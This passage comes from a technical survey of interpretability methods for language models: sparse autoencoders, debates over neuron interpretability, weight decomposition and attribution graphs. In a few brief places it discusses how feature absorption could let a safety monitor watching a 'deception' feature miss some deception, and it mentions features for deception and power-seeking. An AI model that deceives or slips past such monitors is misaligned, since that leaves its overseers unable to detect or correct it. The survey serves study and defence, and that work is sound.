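| Features | 4,096 (main dictionary) | 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead features | 4% | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% |
| Quality of reconstruction | Keeps 79% of the neuron layer's benefit | Explains at least 65% of variation | Performs like a model with 10% of the training compute |

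The three figures in the last row measure different things, so they don't show which dictionary was best. A dictionary can explain most of the variation in the activations and still lose details that matter for prediction.

The numbers also don't measure how hard it was to interpret the GPT-4 features. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, many features were active with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent, and the company had no good way to check whether its interpretations were valid.

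### Larger public catalogues and shorter summaries

Claude and GPT-4 are closed, so outsiders could not use these dictionaries on them. The largest public effort, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers the open Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion weights. It provides SAEs for every layer, as well as transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP blocks. To produce the collection, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion weights, around 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

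At two bytes per number, storing Kimi K3's residual stream after one layer would take about 570 terabytes for 40 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used. Storing it after all 93 layers would take 53 petabytes.

A catalogue of this size gives researchers too much to read. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment with "turn-averaged" SAEs, which could shorten the list. Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over each message and trained an SAE on the averages. The 500-token answer would then have only 100 active features.

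They tried this on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator would want to know.

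Averaging loses detail. When Claude had to pick out a message from a set of ten using only a list of the message's features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. But it preferred the turn-averaged list as a description of the whole message in 77% of comparisons. These results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, suggest that turn-averaged dictionaries are better suited to finding suspicious messages and ordinary ones to examining what happened at a particular word.

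### Missing concepts and unexplained activity

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. To find out why some concepts were missing, they looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones rarely did.

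A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when it made up slightly less than one token in N, where N is the number of working features. With 12 million working features, that is roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. For a single layer of a model as wide as Kimi K3, the encoder and decoder of an SAE that size would together contain about 14 trillion weights, five times as many as the whole model.

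Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set. They expected that finding all the features in all layers with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of active features per token, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction accuracy, and that accuracy improved more slowly for larger models as dictionaries grew.

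A model can represent a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. Failing to find a feature for a dangerous but rarely mentioned chemical is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no information about it.

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Some of it should disappear as dictionaries grow, but perhaps not all. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and the fit was much better with a term that does not shrink with dictionary size. With 128 features active per token, the formula predicts that a fully trained dictionary of 16 million features would leave about 23% of the variation unexplained, and an infinitely large one about 18%.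 These predictions extrapolate far beyond the dictionaries they trained, so the exact numbers may be off.

The team had not expected such a floor and did not know its cause. One possible cause is unstructured noise in the activations, which no dictionary could compress. But noise can't explain all of the missing activity. GPT-4 predicted text much worse with the reconstruction in place, so at least some of what the SAE dropped or distorted was useful to the model.

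### Dictionaries that disagree

Even when a concept does appear, the number of features that represent it depends on the dictionary's size, an effect called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary. It corresponded to two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest, each more specific.

Sometimes splitting reveals a real distinction. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded some of the strings and found that it responded more to base64 that encoded readable text. They had not expected such a small model to make this distinction.

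In other cases it is less clear that splitting reflects the model. One dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the", each in a different kind of text. The model might represent "the" in physics text separately, because doing so allows sharper predictions about the next word than adding "comes after *the*" to "physics". Or the model might keep the word and the topic separate, and the SAE might combine them because its training penalizes two active features more than one. Bricken and colleagues thought the first explanation was at least partly right but could not rule out the second.

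The same incentive also causes a subtler fault called absorption. Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "snake" along (0, 1), and text about a snake gives the activation (3, 4). An SAE with a feature for each has a total strength of 7, and so a penalty of 0.7 at λ = 0.1. If it instead learns a snake feature along (0.6, 0.8), which already includes the animal part, the reconstruction is equally good, but the strength is 5 and the penalty is only 0.5. The "animal" feature then does not activate on snakes, although it activates on other animals and its label looks correct.

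Gaps like this occur in practice. In a random sample of text, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature did not activate on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active at exactly those places. Such a gap would be serious in a safety monitor, because someone watching a "deception" feature could miss a particular sort of deception that had its own feature. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a technique called Matryoshka, partly to correct flaws in its earlier dictionaries. The technique nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which makes general features more likely to cover all their cases.

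A list of directions may be a poor way to describe some representations. If a model stored the months as points around a circle, an SAE could approximate the circle with twelve features, or with fifty that each covered about a week. No number of features would be correct, and they would keep splitting as the dictionary grew. Bricken and colleagues suggested curved representations as one possible reason for the splitting they saw. In October 2025, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, added a study of such geometry in a model performing a counting task.

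The features a dictionary finds also depend partly on chance. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model that differed only in their random starting weights, made a dictionary for each, and matched every feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons, so the features were much more reproducible. The Arabic features matched at 0.91. Some of the poor matches may occur because the two dictionaries split a concept differently, and others because the models themselves differ.

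### Features in a network that has learned nothing

An SAE might pick up patterns in the text itself even if the model had learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained model, which kept the same weights but erased anything the model had learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations and labelled the features in the usual way.

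The automatic labels for the shuffled model had a higher median score than those for the trained one. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to one token, such as "file" or "nature", wherever it occurred, which made them very easy to describe and predict. These features exist because different tokens enter the network as different lists of numbers, which remain distinguishable even after passing through random weights. The shuffled model's other features scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

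Other measures did separate the two models. Human ratings favoured the trained model's features, but the clearest difference was in the features' effects on the output. The team gave Claude a feature's label and a mixture of tokens, and asked it to pick out the tokens that the feature made more likely. Claude was right about 74% of the time for a typical feature of the trained model, 53% for a typical neuron, and 50% for the shuffled model, no better than guessing.

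This answers the objection that features only reflect the text, at least for that small model. But the labelling score still doesn't work as evidence. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen features from Claude 3 Sonnet got better automatic scores than randomly chosen neurons, but a network with shuffled weights could pass the same comparison. The "dead salmon" paper by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues collects similar failures.

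The output test is also harder to apply to production models. In a one-layer model, a feature changes the scores for the next token almost directly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, half the model's layers lie between the dictionary and the output, so researchers have to change a feature, run the model and see how the output changes. The steering results for the bridge and code-error features are much better evidence of what those features do than their labels alone. But researchers picked those features individually from millions, and nobody has tested the typical feature as thoroughly.

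### Finding out which features matter

Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, seeking power and producing biological weapons. This was not very surprising, since the training text contains many stories about betrayal and killer robots, and a model needs some representation of lying to follow a plot. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. It would be more informative to know when such a feature becomes active and whether it changes the model's answer.

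How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its importance. The team gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and asked which features made "sad" more likely than "happy". Leaving aside features that respond to the start of any text, the three most strongly active on average were for wanting to be alone, for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and for the word "alone". When the team ablated each active feature in turn, the two with the largest effect were the feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness that was not among the strongest three.

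Ablating features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each feature at each position. Attribution is a faster method that estimates all the effects at once. It measures how sensitive the difference between the two words' scores is to a small change along each feature's direction, then multiplies this sensitivity by the feature's strength. This assumes the effect is proportional to the feature's strength, which is only roughly true. In the team's examples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects they measured by ablation.

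Attribution also helped the team interpret a feature that seemed to represent addition in code. The feature was active on the name of a function that added two numbers, and even on the name of one that only called another function to add them. When Claude worked out what an addition program would print, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effects. The team then clamped the feature at five times its maximum activation and gave Claude a program that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

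Here a catalogue entry led to a successful prediction about the model's behaviour, which is an insight by the standard of Sharkey and colleagues. The explanation is still incomplete because the dictionary covers only one layer. The feature gives later layers the information that the function adds, but the dictionary cannot show how earlier layers derived this from the code or how later layers produced the 3.

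## Measuring neurons and weights directly

A sparse autoencoder explains a model through a second network, which misses some of what the model represents and adds its own quirks. Researchers could avoid both problems by studying the model's neurons or weights directly. Most of the field gave up on neurons around 2023, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this was too early.

### The evidence against neurons

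The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even less promising. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability scale. The same year, an OpenAI team used a language model to write and score explanations of neurons. According to Cammarata, who started that project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable even by the team's most generous measure.

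The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The easiest to picture has two neurons and two features, one along (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (−0.8, 0.6). There are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. But each feature changes both neurons, so each neuron on its own responds to a mixture of the two.

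### Neurons that grow by association

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. In his October 2026 essay he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In that version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, where larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced a network to pack unrelated things together, the small versions should have had the most neurons that responded to unrelated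 things.

He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new functions during training by extending the ones it already has. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. If a neuron's functions grew out of one another, a researcher can look for the link between them, whereas knowing one function reveals nothing about the others if the network packs concepts together arbitrarily.

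The danger is that someone looking for a link between two concepts can almost always find one. Tracking a neuron during training guards against this, because training snapshots show the order in which it acquired its functions. When those snapshots are not public, researchers can examine only the finished model.

Cammarata has done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. He counts the positive and negative extremes of each neuron separately, as "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

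These percentages depend on how far down the range of activations an auditor looks, and on what counts as one job. One neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines also. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which Cammarata's tool did not detect because it processed only the preceding text. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, he puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He considers all these numbers rough. Even if they are right, Kimi K3's neurons have about 500 million poles, so 2 to 4% would be 10 to 20 million unexplained poles.

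### Testing the neurons of one model

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the more technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They also work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that researchers can read these models. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active on each token.

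Its neurons are gated. For a residual stream x, each neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are its two lists of input weights. Its list of output weights is w. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −3, the activation is about −11.8. If g · x is −4 instead, the gate is closed and the activation is only about 0.2. A strong activation of either sign therefore needs an open gate, and the sign depends on u · x.

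The team considered three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless for interpretation. The neurons' effects might have been spread over a great many weak activations, their functions might have been too varied to describe briefly, or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict anything.

To test for the first, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, in every layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0, this rise would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. The result counts against one version of superposition, in which the model keeps many important features in faint patterns across thousands of neurons, because removing the faint activations should then have raised the loss much more. But the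 loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small rise could hide serious damage to a rare skill.

To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its strong activations and which later ones used its output. They then grouped the activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The team accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these had only a few modes.

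AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested these descriptions in several ways:

| Test | What a model does with the description | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% correct | Random text |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablation | The most that could be restored |
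| Synthesis | Writes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in the corpus | 10 billion tokens of text |

Detection is the easiest of these, because random text is usually about something unrelated. It is also a poor guide to how well a description would work as an alarm. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. The judge would flag about 50 of 1,000 ordinary passages by mistake, along with the single real one. Méloux and colleagues argue in their "dead salmon" paper that researchers should test an explanation against explicit rivals. For example, a neuron described as responding to Colorado might respond to any western state, and only text about Utah or Wyoming could distinguish the two explanations.

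Simulation is more informative because it tests whether a description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. The researchers remove the neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replace it with activations predicted from the description. The 73% is a share of the increase in loss that could be reversed, which may be less than the total increase. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was reversible, a score of 73% would mean the simulation reversed 0.0058 and left 0.0042. The test also covers only strong activations, where the descriptions are most precise.

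The choice of text may matter more than any of these numbers. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), points out that the field hopes to explain what models do in unfamiliar situations, so results on familiar text are weak evidence that it can. It suggests testing on prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, gibberish, rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The synthesis test goes somewhat beyond ordinary text, but it aims to activate one neuron strongly and doesn't check whether a description still holds when someone tries to make the model misbehave.

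### Reading a neuron by its output

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They worked in Anthropic's Fellows Program, so their study checks Goodfire's position from a separate organisation. They read a neuron's output weights with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say.

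One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it helps to look at a neuron's outputs as well as its inputs. It is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. The inputs alone seem unrelated, and an automated description written from the activating texts didn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always adds a positive multiple of −w to the stream, and a researcher who read w itself would get the sign of its effect wrong.

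Shone and Dunlap used this approach to re-examine three objections to neurons.

In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron could still be polysemantic, active in many unrelated contexts, if it usually contributes only one concept at a time.

Another objection was that models seem to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 25. The researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Someone tracing a computation could then compare an early neuron's output with what a late neuron responds to, without translating between layers.

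The last objection was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This turned out to be correct, but less damaging than researchers had assumed. Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled it. But making a model forget a fact, such as a dangerous piece of chemistry, would require changing many neurons, which may also support harmless facts about related subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap went on to use neurons as detectors of harmful text and as steering directions.

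Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning or several depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies five criteria researchers use to say that a unit has a single meaning: it is active on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or it can't be split into smaller parts. The "John" neuron fails the test of coherent inputs but does much better on causal role. The low scores of 2023 came mainly from tests of whether a neuron's inputs made sense together, while the high scores of 2026 come partly from tests of what the neuron does. The models, the labelling tools and the attention given to strong activations also changed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement.

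### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire published its sparsity measurements for only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons (about 1.3 million compared with 37,000), so the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

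| Family | Range of sizes | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This is consistent with the claim that most neurons are legible, since every one of the 286,000 might have a clear label. But it means that a full account of a single token gets longer as models grow, even though the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of weights. Nobody would read such an account by hand, so researchers would have to pick out the neurons that matter for a particular question. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work at the research organisation Transluce showed that circuits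 built from neurons can be small and still reproduce the model's behaviour.

The group also questioned how Goodfire counted neurons. Besides the experts that the router chooses for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token. Goodfire left it untouched and didn't include it in its percentage. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Those numbers fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512. When the group instead ranked all the neurons together, so that weak activations in the shared expert could also be removed, the model needed only 12% of them to stay within the same budget. By that count the model is still sparse, but less so than Goodfire's figure suggests.

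Another objection is that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. If these are mostly about chemistry, every neuron in the expert will look like a chemistry specialist, whatever it does. inneratom-ai tested this on two mixture-of-experts models by using k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the same tokens by similarity. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as they did with the real router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is present, and the result there could be different. The group has also announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's estimate of 90%.

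### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

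One of her arguments is that the residual stream has to carry information between all the layers, while the neurons far outnumber its dimensions. Each neuron therefore has much less need to represent several features at once.

Overlapping directions cause small errors in every reading, and Linsefors argues that if the neurons overlapped as well, each step of computation would add to those errors. A network could devote neurons to correcting them, as in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues, but she thinks this would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a method for dividing weights into parts, described below, that found fewer working parts than neurons in a small model's MLP layers. Compression of the kind found in toy models should have produced more parts than neurons.

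She has to explain how models store so many facts. If features don't share neurons, a model would seem to need a neuron for every fact. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a model could instead represent a fact as a combination of neurons for more general concepts. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 neurons out of 1,000. A model couldn't use all of those combinations and still keep them distinct, but it could store far more than 1,000 facts.

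Linsefors presents this as her current belief, and most of the support for it comes from toy models and one small language model. The measurements on larger models are consistent with it but don't settle the question. Goodfire's ablation result suggests that weak activations carry little of what the model needs for ordinary text, but it can't rule out a few important features that exist only in weak patterns.

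### Taking the weights apart

Neurons are only one possible unit of analysis. A computation can involve parts of many neurons, and attention layers have no neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose dividing up the weights instead. The paper's core team works at Goodfire, and Linsefors is one of the outside co-authors.

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The method writes it as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far the input points along one direction and writes that amount along another. The same matrix has many such divisions, as this one shows:

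W = [2 1; 0 1]

The semicolon separates the two rows. Suppose the inputs to this matrix are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1). One division has two pieces, A and B. A reads the first number and writes (2, 0) for each unit of it. B reads the second number and writes (1, 1) for each unit. The input (3, 0) needs only A, which gives (6, 0), and the input (0, 2) needs only B, which gives (2, 2). Another division has one piece for each row of the matrix. Its pieces also add up to W, but the input (0, 2) now needs both. The first division is better because it explains the inputs with fewer pieces.

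The training procedure looks for pieces with this property across a large body of text. It also requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, with a remainder term for whatever they miss, and that the pieces not needed for an input can be removed in any combination, fully or partially, without changing the output. Testing different combinations is necessary because pieces can cancel out. If two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same number, removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary even though both are active, but removing only one changes that number.

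Nobody can test every combination of removals, and the method has developed largely through ways around this and other computational limits. The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used components each as large as the whole model. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, switched to the small pieces described above and tested random combinations of removals. The 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Random removals tend to cause errors that partly cancel, so they can miss a combination in which all the errors push the output the same way.

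The removal condition should also prevent the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders. An SAE can have eleven features for San Francisco because its encoder selects which one to activate. Pieces of a weight matrix have no encoder to select among them, so if two nearly identical pieces read the same direction, both respond to the same input, and removing either would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than in transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLP blocks, and a better balance between sparsity and accuracy under standard training. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

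They obtained these results on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The clearest gain was in attention, where many computations were spread over several heads. For example, a piece of the query weights responds to some forms of the verb "to be", a piece of the key weights responds to "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Studying the heads one by one would have shown only fragments of this. The team also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They also used their account of the pieces to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. Such an edit is hard to plan with an SAE or a transcoder, because their features don't correspond to particular weights in the original model.

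Kimi K3 has about 40,000 times as many weights, and the first independent test suggests that VPD doesn't scale easily. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. The researchers showed a language model judge five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, the judge scored 20% with VPD's pieces, the same as guessing, and 62% with pieces from the researchers' own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). VPD's pieces were also much more redundant, with an average overlap of 0.44 between the tokens that activated them, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

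ASPD pairs each piece of a weight matrix with a feature of the activations, and uses the piece only when that feature is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD's training relies partly on changes in the model's final output, which may be many layers away. The method worked on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. On GPT-2 small, an older model, ASPD recovered known parts of the mechanism that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

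However, Cao and colleagues left out two of VPD's requirements, that the pieces add up to the real weights and that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because including them had mixed or harmful effects. Those requirements were the main reason to believe that VPD's pieces are the model's own mechanisms. The comparison also comes from the developers of the competing method, and it covers single matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. Nobody has yet shown that a method can keep VPD's guarantees on a model as large as those companies release.

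### Connections between legible parts

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has a function a person can state in a sentence, the full list would have hundreds of millions of entries. Researchers would still have to trace the connections between neurons, as they would with a complete list of features. Kimi K3 has about 30 quadrillion pairs of neurons in which one could influence the other through the residual stream.

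In principle, the connections between parts of a model can be read from its weights. Multiplying one part's output weights by another's input weights gives a "virtual weight", the direct effect of the first part on the second in any context. But superposition in the residual stream, which even Linsefors accepts, also links unrelated parts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Even perfect labels for the parts wouldn't remove or identify these connections.

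Turner and colleagues at Anthropic are trying to tell real connections from interference. They trained a one-layer transformer so that they could list its virtual weights, and scored each weight by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss had predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit. Anthropic's researchers had also found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features they join were never active together. Discarding such weights would make the connections between features much easier to follow, but it would also remove any weight that matters only when an unusual prompt activates both features at once.

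## Case studies of how a model reaches an answer

A production model has too many connections to trace, but only a small share of them matter for any one answer. Many researchers therefore do case studies, in which they choose a prompt, or a set of similar prompts, and try to explain how the model predicts the next word.

### Circuits found by hand

The standard early example is a study of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They patched and ablated attention heads and arrived at a three-step account. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group of heads attend less to "John". Those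 heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The account covers 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. With the other heads fixed at their average output, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" was 87% of its usual size. Some of the 26 heads push against the right answer, and the team could only guess why. The account covers only one kind of sentence, and the same heads do other work on other text.

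A year later, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind tried the approach on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions, but not how it knows which answer is right. The usual tools still worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers. Some of the heads seemed to find the correct letter by its place in the list, but when the team replaced A to D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

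For studies like these, researchers first need a good guess about the mechanism, then experiments designed specifically to test it. Later researchers automated the search for important attention heads and layers, but identifying these parts doesn't show what each one contributes.

### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's interpretability team wanted a method that would suggest a mechanism as well as test one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that led to one output token on one prompt.

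The method starts with a transcoder. Unlike an SAE, it learns to compute an MLP block's output from its input, so its features stand in for the neurons' work. The team used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

strengths at layer *l* = JumpReLU(encoder of *l* × stream at *l*)

rebuilt MLP output at layer *n* = sum over all layers *l* ≤ *n* of (decoder from *l* to *n* × strengths at *l*)

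JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Letting each feature write to many layers keeps the diagrams short, because real models often repeat a signal in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer would need a new feature for every repeat. In one comparison on the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

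The team replaces all the MLP blocks with the transcoder and calls the result a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the team corrects it in two ways for a particular prompt. They add the difference between the real and the rebuilt MLP outputs back in as constants, called error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the rescaling steps at the values the real model computed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

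With those parts frozen, one feature's effect on another is a simple product of the first feature's strength and a fixed weight. The input to a feature is the sum of these products. In an invented example, a feature that makes the model say "Austin" might receive:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
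| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. "Texas" supplies half of the total here and "Dallas" supplies an eighth. If "Dallas" also supplies three quarters of the input to "Texas", its influence through "Texas" is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and its influence by both routes is 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5. The team adds up each feature's influence over all routes to decide which features matter most for the output.

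Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and arrows about 500-fold, while keeping roughly 80% of that influence. This often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

A person then groups features that have the same function on this prompt. When the model completed the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each for a different use of the word. The team merged the three because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate this step, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

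The finished diagram describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the output change as the diagram predicts. If the diagram has an arrow from A to B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the arrow and the experiment rely on the same frozen attention. Researchers therefore learn more from the effects on the features that B feeds and on the word the model outputs.

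### Dallas, Texas, Austin

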